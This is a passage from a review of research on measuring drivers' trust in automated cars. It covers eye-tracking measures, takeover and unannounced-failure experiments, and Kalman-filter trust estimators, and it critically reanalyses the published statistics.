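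A study of calibration needs cars that differ in capability, but this difference complicates the correlation between trust and gaze. Suppose that people with the poor car rate their trust around 3 and watch the road about half the time, while people with the perfect car rate theirs around 5 and watch a quarter of the time. The pooled correlation will be strong even if ratings don't predict gaze within either group, because poor driving could separately lower trust and make people watch the road more. To show that gaze measures trust, researchers need to find the correlation among people who had the same car.

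Zhang and colleagues had 48 people in the same simulated car watch videos on a tablet mounted at the steering wheel for 30 minutes and brake whenever a pedestrian appeared. They divided the drivers into high-trust and low-trust groups by questionnaire score. The high-trust group spent significantly more time looking at the video, but the groups did not differ significantly in how long they looked at the area in front of the car (p = 0.117). That difference was largest in the first ten minutes, when the high-trust group looked at the area for 253 seconds and the low-trust group for 348. Even then, it fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

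The evidence that gaze reflects trust is even weaker for passengers. In *Real autonomous driving from a passengers perspective* (2019), people rode in a car that they believed either a computer or a human was driving. They looked more at safety-relevant areas when they thought the car was driving itself, particularly on a real road. However, this belief affected their trust ratings mainly in the simulator, where driving style also changed trust ratings but not gaze. Correlations between gaze and trust were smaller than those reported for drivers. This may be because passengers can usually do nothing about a problem they see. If so, gaze will also be a poorer measure of trust in cars that people cannot take over.

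### A field test in which gaze and ratings disagreed

*Vehicle Automation Field Test* (Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues, 2020) studied thirteen drivers on a closed track in Germany. The car kept itself in its lane at 60 km/h, with no other traffic. Each driver let the car steer while doing nothing else, while reading tongue twisters aloud from a phone, and while typing them on a keyboard with an unfamiliar layout. The car issued a takeover request twenty seconds after the driver let go of the wheel.

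Drivers looked up from the phone an average of 2.2 times while reading and 1.5 times while typing, for about half a second each. If these counts cover the full twenty seconds, drivers watched the road for about 1.4 seconds while reading and 0.7 seconds while typing. The researchers infer from this that drivers were absorbed in the tasks, trusted the automation and were not worried about a failure. But fewer drivers reported trusting the system during the tasks. Eleven of the thirteen reported trusting it when they had no other task, six when they were reading and only three when they were typing.

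The inference from gaze is the weaker of the two inferences because the researchers had told drivers to keep the system on until the takeover request, and had chosen tasks that forced them to look away. Typing on an unfamiliar keyboard requires more looking than reading does, regardless of how much the driver trusts the system. A driver who distrusted the system but wanted to follow the instructions would have produced much the same gaze data.

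The published test of the reports wrongly treats each pair of conditions as answers from 26 people, although the same thirteen drivers answered both times. Under a test that counts only the drivers who changed their answers, the fall from eleven to three is still significant, whichever drivers changed (p is at most 0.04), but the fall from eleven to six is not (p is at least 0.06).

It is also unclear what the drivers meant. The car steered equally well whether or not they were typing, so their answers should have stayed the same if they were judging only its capability. Many were probably saying how comfortable they felt letting the car steer when they could not catch its mistakes. Unease about this is sensible and fits the part of Lee and See's definition that concerns vulnerability, but it is not an estimate of how well the car steers.

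The reports are therefore better evidence of whether these drivers trusted the car, while the gaze record is better evidence of whether they would have seen it drifting out of its lane. The gaze record suggests that many would have noticed late. People can look away from the road even when they don't trust the car to cope, because an experimenter has asked them to or, on a public road, because a message has arrived. A monitoring system that took their downcast eyes for trust might respond by explaining the car's limits, which they were already worried about.

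A more informative gaze result from the test is that, in most cases, drivers looked up from the phone more often when the car approached a curve, whichever task they were doing. The increase can't be due to their instructions, which had not changed. The researchers interpret it as concern about how the system would handle the curve. If the system was less reliable there, the drivers were checking at the right time. But people also look at curves when they steer for themselves, so some of the increase may have been habit.

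Gaze and trust ratings also gave different results when speed changed in the 2021 test on the straight track. When the car went at 50 km/h instead of 30, drivers doing the colour task looked up about 40% more often, and their average glance at the phone shortened from 4.35 to 2.09 seconds. Glances did not shorten significantly when drivers were typing. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the speeds. Drivers may have looked up more often simply because the car was covering ground faster. It travels about 36 metres in 4.35 seconds at 30 km/h and about 29 metres in 2.09 seconds at 50 km/h, so a driver who wanted to look up every thirty metres or so would have to look up more often at the higher speed, even without trusting the car any less. The test could also have missed a small fall in trust because it had only fourteen drivers, and they had less to fear at either speed because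 a supervisor in the passenger seat was ready to take control.

### The order in which the eyes move

All the measures so far ignore where the eyes go next. Gaze transition entropy measures how unpredictable the shifts between areas are. If pᵢ is the share of looks that fall on area i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that someone looking at area i will look at area j next, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

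Two hypothetical operators each monitor three displays. One always looks at them in the same order, and the other chooses at random between the two displays not currently in view. Both look at each display a third of the time. The first operator's next look is completely predictable, so its entropy is 0 bits. The second operator's next look is equally likely to go to either of two displays, so its entropy is 1 bit. A related measure, stationary gaze entropy, depends only on how evenly the looks are spread, so it is 1.58 bits for both operators.

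In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (2026), Yamani, Jackson and colleagues applied these measures to eye movements from an earlier experiment with the kind of cockpit simulation that researchers use to study complacency. They compared entropy with people's trust in the system's performance, process and purpose. People who trusted its performance more moved their eyes more randomly. The researchers found no credible relationship between entropy and trust in the system's process or purpose.

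The obvious explanation for the link between random gaze and high trust is that people who think the automation works well don't bother with a fixed routine for checking it. But random gaze could also cause high trust, because people who scan haphazardly may miss failures and so tend to think the automation performs well. Their trust would then probably be too high. Ratings and eye movements alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a count of the failures each person noticed would help.

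Entropy was probably unrelated to process and purpose because participants in such a simulation see the automation succeed or fail throughout the session but learn little about how it works or why its designers built it. Their beliefs about process and purpose are therefore unlikely to change how they scan. The result means that entropy tracks, at best, one of the three grounds on which Lee and See say trust rests. An operator who trusts a system because of its record and one who trusts it because they understand its design may report equal trust but scan quite differently.

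Entropy also changes for reasons unrelated to trust. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, found that both kinds of entropy fell when the tracking task in a cockpit simulation needed more continuous monitoring. De Bruyne, De Leersnijder and colleagues (2024) explored transition entropy as a measure of how well trainees assemble cables. According to PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots*, people in the monitoring role switched between tasks more often than those who were flying. Someone who trusts the automation, is doing an easier task or has been assigned to monitor might therefore show a similar pattern. Kohn and colleagues report that earlier attempts to infer trust from the location and pattern of eye movements gave inconsistent results.

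The right level of entropy in an operator's scanning depends on the situation. An operator who checks the displays in a regular order leaves none unchecked for long, which is useful when failures disappear after ten seconds. But an operator who keeps to that order when one display suddenly becomes urgent is scanning badly.

### What else attracts the eyes

Where people look can depend more on how appealing their other activity is than on how much they trust the automation. Zhang and colleagues showed some drivers the news and others variety shows, which ten people had previously rated as more interesting. The type of video significantly affected how long drivers looked at the area in front of the car, but their level of trust did not. A researcher who compared a driver watching a comedy with one watching the news could easily mistake the effect of the video for a difference in trust.

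Tired drivers may look up less even though their trust in the car hasn't changed, which is a reason to keep sessions short, as Zhang and colleagues did. Warnings make drivers look up more, as in the French simulator, but a driver who trusts the system completely may still look up at an alert. Drivers can also check a car without looking, by feeling it brake or swerve. Most stationary simulators don't reproduce those sensations, so people may need to look more in them than they would on a road.

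Drivers can look at something without understanding it. Someone may stare at roadworks without knowing that the crossed lane markings will confuse the automated steering, and some drivers have crashed into obstacles they were looking at because they expected the car to avoid them. Their gaze would suggest caution, even though they clearly trusted the car too much. Gaze is better evidence of what a driver has missed, since a driver who never looks up can't see a hazard, but it doesn't show why the driver didn't look.

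Zhang and colleagues could check whether drivers were watching enough, because every driver had pedestrians to detect. Drivers who looked longer at the area in front braked in time for more pedestrians. The high-trust group braked in time for fewer, so they were watching too little for the job they had been given. This doesn't show that they overestimated the car. The instructions left braking for pedestrians to the driver, so even someone with an accurate view of the automation had no reason to expect it to brake for them.

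### How much watching the system warrants

Frequent checking is a sign of distrust only if it exceeds what the system's reliability and the consequences of a failure warrant. At Level 2, a driver who never looks away may just be obeying the rule to watch the road. At Level 3, constant watching is more than the design requires, though a driver might have reasons for it other than doubt about the car.

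A fall in checking is just as hard to judge without a standard. Under the square-root rule for checking machines, a machine that fails a hundredth as often needs a tenth as many checks. Suppose an operator who has been checking an old machine at the recommended rate moves to a new one that fails a hundredth as often, and checks it half as often. The operator's gaze has changed in the right direction, and a rating would probably show increased trust, but the operator is still checking five times as often as the rule recommends. If the new machine failed as often as the old one, the same change in gaze would leave the operator checking half as often as the rule recommends.

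Some researchers have begun to relate gaze to what the system can do. In *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, people working alongside an artificial agent looked back at it more often in complex environments and less often when the agent was versatile. One would expect this if people check more when the agent's help is more likely to fall short, but it doesn't show whether they checked the right amount. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, used eye movements to assess whether operators' trust was calibrated in a task where they judged alarms. They also recorded the system's logs. Some record of this kind is needed because the same look at an alarm may be necessary if the alarm is often wrong but wasted if it is almost always right.

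## Takeover requests and unannounced failures

Eye tracking shows where drivers look while the automation is working. Researchers test whether drivers can step in when it fails by putting the car in a situation it can't handle and recording what the driver does. They usually expect drivers who trust the car too much to respond late or not at all.

Researchers use takeover requests, in which the car warns the driver to resume control, to test whether the driver can do so when called. They use unannounced failures, in which the car stays switched on but acts wrongly without warning, to test whether the driver notices the need to intervene. A driver who responds promptly to every alarm but never looks up without one will pass the first test and fail the second. In the Korean experiment, takeover times did not change detectably as trust grew, but the experiment used only requests, so it could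 not show whether its drivers would have noticed a failure on their own.

What a late response shows about trust also depends on the level of automation. A Level 3 driver who responds slowly to a takeover request may have been absorbed in a film, as the design allows, and was not wrong to rely on the car for a request, since it issued one. A Level 2 driver who misses an unannounced failure has neglected the duty to monitor the car, possibly because of overtrust. But if a Level 3 car fails without warning, the test requires the driver to notice the failure, which the design does not. A driver who then crashes may have trusted the car too much, even though the same trust would have been appropriate if the car had worked as the manual described.

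### Fast reactions and good ones

Researchers measure reaction time from the request, or from the moment a failure becomes visible, to the driver's first action, and they have to choose which action counts. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, observed drivers after takeover requests on a test track and on public roads. They looked at the instrument cluster, put their hands on the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals, but the order and timing varied from driver to driver. They also looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after the request. A driver who has switched off the automation may therefore be recorded as having taken over while still looking at the dashboard. Pipkorn objects that most earlier studies judged safety by a single response time, which hides such cases.

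Measured response times also depend on when timing starts and what the car announces. In *Conduite complètement automatisée*, a French thesis on fully automated driving, Payre (2015) timed the same drivers in three simulator takeovers. They took an average of 8.7 seconds to respond to the first planned takeover, 4.3 seconds to an emergency alarm, and 6.8 seconds to a second planned takeover. The faster emergency response does not mean that they trusted the car half as much. In the planned takeovers, a voice first announced that the automated zone was about to end, then asked for a takeover five seconds later. Payre suggests that drivers were quicker the second time because they had understood the system and no longer waited for the whole message.

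Drivers can react quickly but badly. A driver who swerves into the next lane after half a second without checking the mirror may hit another car, yet has a better reaction time than one who looks around for two seconds and then changes lanes smoothly. Researchers therefore also measure the quality of the response, for example how accurately drivers use the pedals. *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery* also describes a later experiment in which Payre measured both reaction time and pedal accuracy in 113 drivers. Drivers who were doing another task when the automation failed reacted more slowly but used the pedals just as accurately. Drivers with more thorough training did better on both measures.

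Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, or the time left before a crash if nothing changes. Researchers usually report the lowest value during the event, and often treat anything below 1.5 seconds as critical. This measure takes account of weak braking as well as late braking, which reaction time does not. But it can also make a calm stop look dangerous. Suppose that a driver brakes steadily with deceleration a and stops g metres short of a barrier. At speed v, the distance left is g + v²/(2a), so

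time to collision = g/v + v/(2a)

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

lowest time to collision = √(2g/a)

A driver who brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and stops 2 metres short of an obstacle has a lowest time to collision of 1.4 seconds. This counts as critical, although the car is moving at only about 10 km/h at that moment.

None of these measures trust itself, because a driver may react quickly out of distrust, practice or fright, and slowly because the road ahead is clear. To connect reactions with trust, researchers need to change the driver's trust, or at least measure it, before testing how the driver reacts.

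### Three attempts to link trust to reactions

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) changed drivers' trust through what they told them beforehand. They gave some of the 40 drivers an introduction meant to raise their trust and the others one meant to lower it. All the drivers then used the same simulated Level 3 car on a motorway for 17 minutes, with another task to do between traffic situations. Taking over was optional in two of the three situations and necessary to avoid a collision in the third.

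The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers who received the trust-raising introduction looked less at the road and the instrument cluster and more at their other task. In the critical situation, they took over 1.15 seconds later on average, and their lowest time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, and none of the other drivers did. If each group had 20 drivers, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

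This is fairly strong evidence that an introduction can make drivers less ready to take over. It is weaker evidence about trust, because an introduction that lowers trust may also tell drivers which dangers to look for. The collisions also don't show that the more cautious group had calibrated trust. Its members trusted the car little enough to avoid a collision in this situation, but they may have watched it more than necessary elsewhere.

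The optional situations could help to settle that, but the result is puzzling, because greater trust should have made drivers less likely to overrule the car. According to the study's abstract, the odds of overruling it were 3.65 and 5 times higher in the group with the trust-raising introduction. Unless the groups are swapped in the abstract, these drivers relied on the car less when they had a choice, even though they watched it less.

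Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed some drivers how certain the car's automated system was that it could cope, using seven bars in the instrument cluster. A control group had no such display. Drivers with the bars took over faster when they needed to, although they spent more time on things other than driving. They also reported less trust in the car, whereas a researcher who measured only their gaze would have concluded that they trusted it more.

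The display can explain this combination because, like the spoken warnings in the experiment by Petersen and colleagues, it reduced drivers' need to check the road. They could look away while the display showed high certainty and get ready when the bars dropped. *Automation Transparency* describes a later simulator experiment in which drivers similarly adjusted their behaviour to several levels of displayed uncertainty. However, drivers who use such a display may come to rely on the bars instead of judging the car for themselves. The bars would help them prepare for difficulties that the system detects, but not for those it misses.

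Payre's experiment, also published as the article *Fully Automated Driving* (2015), compared two kinds of practice. Sixty-nine drivers practised for three minutes in a simulated car that drove itself at 130 km/h. In the simple version, they switched the automation on and took over once, at the end. The elaborate version added overtaking, being overtaken, and an extra takeover, when the automation switched itself off and an alarm sounded three times. Everyone then drove the same 18-minute route. Near the end, the automation broke down, an alarm sounded, and a voice and a screen announced "system failure". The car stopped steering and gradually slowed down, but no message told the driver to take over.

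After simple practice, drivers who reported more trust responded more slowly to the alarm (r = 0.63), but after elaborate practice they did not (r = −0.08). Payre concludes that good practice can offset the harmful effect of overtrust on reaction time. But elaborate practice did not lower trust. Mean trust was 5.47 out of 7, compared with 5.03 after simple practice, and the difference was not significant. If elaborate practice helped, it changed how trusting drivers responded to an alarm rather than bringing their trust closer to what the car could do.

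The average reaction times hardly differed either, at 4.09 seconds with elaborate practice and 4.43 with simple practice. Payre also measured trust only after the drive, so the breakdown may have influenced the ratings. A badly frightened driver, for instance, might have reacted fast and then reported low trust. One of the six questions asked about drivers' confidence in their own ability to take over, not their trust in the car.

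The results of the three experiments seem to conflict on how trust relates to reaction time. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers with more trust reacted more slowly. In another, drivers with an uncertainty display reacted faster even though they looked away more. In Payre's experiment, the link between trust and slower reactions depended on practice. These results are easier to reconcile when we consider what each driver had to find out before acting.

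In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers who looked at the road less had more to take in once the situation became critical. Helldin and colleagues gave drivers part of that information in advance, so looking away was less of a disadvantage. Payre's drivers all heard an alarm, so not watching also mattered less, but they had to work out what the alarm meant. Payre acknowledges that some may have thought "system failure" referred to the simulator rather than the simulated car. Drivers who trusted the car a great deal would presumably have been more likely to think so. Drivers with elaborate practice had already heard an alarm as the automation switched off, and knew it meant they had to drive.

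This explanation is a reconstruction, since no single experiment varied the introduction, the display and the practice together. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze similarly complain that researchers often study the effects of secondary tasks, request timing and alert design in isolation.

Payre's drive also included an event in which the car needed no help. While it was overtaking, another vehicle pulled out in front of it, and the automation braked in time. Only six of the 69 drivers took control, and doing so was not significantly related to their trust. The other 63 were right to leave the braking to the car, though some may not have noticed the danger. Events like this matter because someone who takes over at every sign of trouble will do well in any test that consists only of failures.

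### Five drives in a simulated city

A single session gives drivers little time to develop habits. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had people complete five 25-minute drives in a Munich simulator, one or two days apart. The car had Level 2 automation that handled traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs and let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Drivers had a phone holder and a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach. Before every drive, the researchers reminded them that they were responsible for monitoring the car. They also asked drivers to imagine they were on their way home after a busy day and to make the journey as comfortable as possible. A driver monitoring system warned anyone who looked away from the road for too long.

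For 22 drivers, the automation handled every situation until the end of the last drive. For the other 23, it reached five limits in every drive. Some were at fixed places, such as certain left turns, and others occurred in particular conditions, such as heavy rain or a postal van partly blocking the lane. Each time, the car announced the limit with a warning sound and a takeover request, and switched the automation off four seconds later.

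About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, both groups encountered the same unannounced failure. A construction barrier blocked the lane, with a crane behind it and a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres in front. The car did not respond to the sign or the barrier, and the display continued to show the automation as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.79 seconds after passing the sign to avoid a collision.

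| | No announced limits | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Mean trust over all ratings | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Time with eyes off the road | about 20% | about 20% |
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Lowest time to collision under 1.5 seconds | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered the system's limits reacted significantly sooner (p = 0.039). In a random pair with one driver from each group, the driver who had encountered limits would react sooner about 67% of the time. Yet the two groups had spent about the same share of time with their eyes off the road, so a researcher using that share to predict how they would cope with a failure would have expected no difference.

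The monitoring system may partly explain the equal shares, because it kept drivers in both groups from looking away for long. Nkusi and colleagues found differences in more detailed measures of gaze. Among drivers without announced limits, glances away from the road seemed to get longer up to the fourth drive, although the researchers did not test this statistically. They got shorter again in the fifth drive, perhaps because drivers expected something unusual in the final session. Drivers who had met limits seemed to make fewer long glances away and looked significantly more at the instrument cluster.

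Nkusi and colleagues interpret the extra looks at the cluster as better monitoring. They may be right, but takeover requests also appeared there, so drivers may have been checking for a request. Such checks would not have helped with the unannounced failure, when the cluster showed nothing wrong. Before the experiment, the researchers had considered that announced limits might lead drivers to rely on warnings instead of watching the road. The quicker reactions are some evidence against this.

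The collisions are too few to show a difference between the groups, and the counts of critical cases are not much more informative. Nkusi and colleagues report these cases as 42% and 27% of the drivers who intervened after the sign. As shares of all drivers, they are 36% and 17%, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Some of these cases may not have been dangerous. The researchers kept calculating time to collision until the car stopped or changed lanes, so a driver who braked gently and stopped two metres from the barrier would have counted as critical.

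Nkusi and colleagues conclude that announced limits calibrate trust, but the drivers' trust ratings do not support this well. The researchers ran the experiment without limits in spring 2024 and recruited new drivers for the one with limits that autumn, so drivers were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. Before the first drive, when nobody had met a limit, drivers in the later group already trusted the car less by 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.017). By the fifth drive, the gap before driving had grown only slightly, to 0.86 standard deviations. If limits had lowered trust, the gap should have grown as drivers met more of them, but the researchers found no significant difference in how the two groups' trust changed over time. In both groups combined, trust before each drive rose over the first few drives and then levelled off.

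The groups differed in other ways that could affect reactions. About 35% of the drivers who met limits drove every day, compared with 14% of the others, while more of the others had taken part in simulator studies before. Drivers who met limits also had far more practice at taking over, because they received five requests in every drive, and steering around a barrier is fairly similar to steering around a postal van. The quicker reactions may therefore be due to practice or to the choice of participants, even if trust played no part.

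Early interventions are also hard to interpret. Three drivers without announced limits and eight with announced limits took over before reaching the sign, when the car had not yet done anything wrong. They may have learned that this car had trouble with obstacles in its lane, or they might have taken over near any building site. The experiment can't distinguish knowledge of the car's limits from general caution because it had no matching barrier that the car handled correctly. It also couldn't show how trust recovers after the failure, which came near the end of the last drive.

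### Collisions with an obstacle in plain view

An experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018) on a Swedish test track largely rules out the possibility that the collisions in Munich happened because drivers were looking elsewhere. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the part of the experiment in which 76 people supervised a real car for 30 minutes. A safety driver in the back seat operated the car, so it drove more reliably than real automation would have. The researchers had told participants that they must supervise the car throughout and that it might not handle some things, such as objects in the lane.

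The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. At the end of the half hour, the vehicle in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car on the road about 60 metres ahead. Drivers could briefly see the object earlier, from the top of a rise about 11 seconds before they would reach it, until the vehicle in front hid it again. The car neither braked nor gave a warning.

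Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, though Pipkorn and colleagues describe this as one-third. All but one participant kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, nearly half never began to steer, and none braked.

Keeping hands on the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). This is another reason to be cautious about inferring trust from hand position.

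After the event, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the automation to handle it. Forty-six reported high trust, 26 reported low trust, and four were in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at almost the same time, about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But high-trust drivers began to steer only 1.10 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.91 seconds for low-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Among drivers whose hands were off the wheel at the start, those with high trust also took hold of it more than a second later than those with low trust.

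A weakness of these ratings is that people gave them after they knew what had happened. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag without steering may decide that they must have trusted the car, and someone who steered around it may decide that they never did. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the outcome may have influenced the answers, and advise readers to treat the link between trust and response as an association, not as cause and effect.

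Attention earlier in the drive was still relevant. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues (2019), which found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the half hour before the event. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Gaze could therefore have helped to identify drivers at risk only if it was recorded over a long period, because nearly everyone was looking ahead in the last few seconds.

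In her thesis, Pipkorn reports that no driver crashed when an automated car issued a takeover request before the same kind of event. This suggests that drivers could avoid the object once they understood that it was up to them. But the request also instructed them to drive manually and gave them more time, because it came before the object was revealed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting a false belief about the car.

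### What drivers expect the car to do

Drivers can watch a hazard and still not act because they expect the car to. In the Swedish experiment, about 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although it could not respond to the object at all and the researchers had warned them about such objects. This is a more direct sign of overtrust than a general trust score, because what a driver expected of the car in one situation can be compared with what the car could do there.

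Among drivers who avoided the object, 74% also said they had expected the automation to intervene or had been unsure whether it would. Many of them evidently had doubts or stopped waiting in time. A driver's expectations may therefore matter less than how long the driver is prepared to wait for the automation to act.

One theory of how this works draws on the idea, from research on perception, that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and tries to keep its prediction errors small. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to driving. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows on the driver's retina. In manual driving, unexpectedly fast growth is a prediction error, which the driver corrects by braking or steering. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the automation to brake also expects the image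 to grow for a while before the car brakes, so the growth is less surprising and the driver acts later.

The theory fits the delay between surprise and steering, but it doesn't explain why 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues propose that some of them were still predicting how the distance ahead would change, while others were following the situation only in a general way. This is plausible, but they didn't separately measure what drivers were predicting.

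The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a similar gap between looking and acting. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and came closer to a collision. Automation had only one isolated effect on when drivers first looked at a hazard, and according to the paper this may be due to chance. But waiting longer is not always a mistake with Level 2 automation. If the car usually brakes for pedestrians, a driver who brakes as early as in manual driving will often intervene unnecessarily.

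Gaze, reaction time and hand position don't measure what the driver expects the car to do. Researchers could ask the driver, provided they do so before the outcome is known. For example, they could pause a simulation just as an obstacle appears and ask whether the car will brake, steer or carry on, and how sure the driver is. They could then compare the answer with what the car is programmed to do.

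The obstacles would have to include some that the car handles. Suppose it handles five out of ten. A driver who always predicts that it will brake is right five times, and so is a driver who always predicts that it won't. The first would crash and the second would take over needlessly. Neither can tell which obstacles the car handles, but a driver who gets nine predictions right can.

Asking the question would also make drivers more wary, so researchers could not ask it just before timing the same person's reaction to a surprise. They would have to question some drivers and time others. This could show whether a group expects too much of a car, but not whether a particular driver crashed for that reason.

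## Estimating trust from several signals at once

Researchers can pause a simulation to ask what a driver expects the car to do, but they can't pause a drive on a motorway, and rating the car every minute would distract the driver. Glances, takeovers and secondary-task scores can be recorded without asking questions, but each also changes for reasons other than trust. Some researchers therefore use a program that combines several signals and updates its estimate of the driver's trust throughout the drive.

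A car that estimated trust during the drive could issue takeover requests earlier to a driver who trusts it too much, or explain its actions to one who keeps checking it needlessly. A questionnaire given after the drive is too late for either.

Most estimators combine two models. The first describes how trust changes after events, such as a false alarm, and the second describes how trust shows in behaviour, such as how much longer a trusting driver looks at a tablet. The estimator uses the first model to predict the driver's trust and the second to correct the prediction. Using only the event model would let the estimate drift from the actual trust of any driver who reacts unusually to events, while using only the behaviour model would make it jump every time the driver took a long look at the tablet.

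*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) compares ten earlier estimators of mental states such as trust and workload. Seven of them estimate trust. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021) built one of these seven for Level 3 cars. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking something that can only be observed with error, such as an aircraft's position on radar.

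### The Kalman filter, step by step

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues collected data from 80 drivers in a simulator, with much the same search task and stopped vehicles as in their experiment on fog and unreliable warnings. Each driver drove once on a straight road and once on a curvy road, with twelve events per drive. One group received only correct alarms. In the other three groups, four of the twelve events were errors, with either four false alarms, four misses, or two of each.

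The event model gives trust T, on a scale from 0 to 100, after each event:

T(next) = a × T(now) + b₁L + b₂F + b₃M + u

L is 1 if the event was a correct alarm and 0 otherwise, and F and M are defined the same way for false alarms and misses. The coefficient a sets how much of the earlier trust carries over, and each b sets how much one kind of event changes trust. The last term, u, is a random change that the model doesn't explain.

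The behaviour model has one equation for each of three observations:

share of time looking at the search task = c₁T + w₁

share of time with the automation on = c₂T + w₂

search points per second = c₃T + w₃

Each w is random error. The researchers assumed that all three observations rise in proportion to trust, but they doubt this holds for the search score, because a driver who trusts the car too much may make mistakes that lower the score.

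The filter then repeats two steps. After each event, it computes a predicted trust level from the event model, together with a variance that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. It then compares the prediction with the driver's behaviour and moves the estimate part of the way toward what the behaviour suggests. That fraction is called the gain:

gain = prediction variance / (prediction variance + observation variance)

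Suppose, as an invented example with one observation, that a driver's estimated trust is 63, with a variance of 90, when the car gives a false alarm. The event model lowers trust by 3 points and adds 10 to the variance because drivers react differently, so the prediction is 60 with a variance of 100. The driver then spends 75% of the time looking at the tablet. If the behaviour model predicts that drivers with trust of 75 do this on average, the observation counts as a trust measurement of 75. Its variance is 300 because drivers with the same trust look at the tablet for quite different lengths of time.

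| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 100 / (100 + 300) | 0.25 |
| New estimate | 60 + 0.25 × (75 − 60) | 63.75 |
| New variance | (1 − 0.25) × 100 | 75 |

The estimate ends up slightly higher than it was before the false alarm. Similarly, one of the real drivers reported less trust after a false alarm, but the filter's estimate rose because the driver then looked at the tablet more, used the automation more and scored better. Either the behaviour or the report was a poor guide to this driver's trust, and the filter's output doesn't show which.

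The new variance doesn't depend on what the driver did. If the driver had looked at the tablet only 20% of the time, the estimate would have fallen to 50, but its variance would still have been 75. In a basic Kalman filter, uncertainty therefore shrinks just as much after an observation far from the prediction as after one close to it.

Combining several signals can make this false confidence worse. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues treated the errors in their three observations as independent. Three independent observations of 75, each with a variance of 300, count as one observation of 75 with a variance of 100, so the estimate would rise to 67.5 and its variance would fall to 50. But the researchers did not allow drivers to search while driving manually, and drivers could hardly search without looking at the tablet, so if a driver searched more out of boredom, all three signals would rise together.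 If the three signals shared exactly the same error, the second and third would add no information, and the correct estimate would still be 63.75 with a variance of 75.

### How close the estimates came

The researchers fitted the model to 76 drivers and tested it on the other four, one from each group. The typical error was below 10 points for one of the four and below 20 for the other three. The estimates generally got closer to the measured trust as a drive went on, although for one driver twelve events were not enough for them to get close.

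These errors are large compared with the changes the filter was supposed to track. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire after each drive, then worked backward from that score using the answers drivers gave after each event. Drivers chose one of five answers, from "Decreased Significantly" to "Increased Significantly", and each step from the middle answer counted as 3 points, so a single event could change measured trust by at most 6 points. The filter might still have followed the rises and falls if most of its error was a constant offset, but an offset of 15 points matters a great deal for judging whether trust is too high.

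Azevedo-Sa and colleagues chose the 3-point step to make the changes noticeable while keeping trust between 0 and 100, and they report that other values between 1 and 3 gave similar results. The trust scores used as the standard therefore depend partly on an assumption about how many points a "significant" decrease represents.

In *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) based their filter on driving behaviour. They likewise report that its error against drivers' own ratings shrank over time. This is encouraging for long journeys, but on a short one, or just after a change of driver, the car would have to act on an estimate that had not yet settled.

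The same event can affect trust differently in different circumstances, which is one likely source of error. Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses*, found that misses harm trust more than false alarms do, and that risky roads strengthen both effects. The filter can represent the difference between misses and false alarms because it has a separate coefficient for each kind of event, but it would need information about the road to represent the effect of risk.

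The driver's actions during an incident may also matter. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) describes a trust model for route planning in which the change in trust depends on the incident, whether the car can handle it, and whether the driver takes over. In an online experiment, trust was more likely to rise when people left the incident to the car, and tended to stay the same or fall when they took over. People who take over don't find out whether the car would have coped, so they have less reason to increase their trust. But taking over may also be a sign that trust has already fallen.

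Drivers also differ from one another, but the Kalman filter used average coefficients for everyone. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues suggest adapting the coefficients to each driver as the car collects data. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) proposes a middle option, grouping people by how their trust changes.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and brain signals

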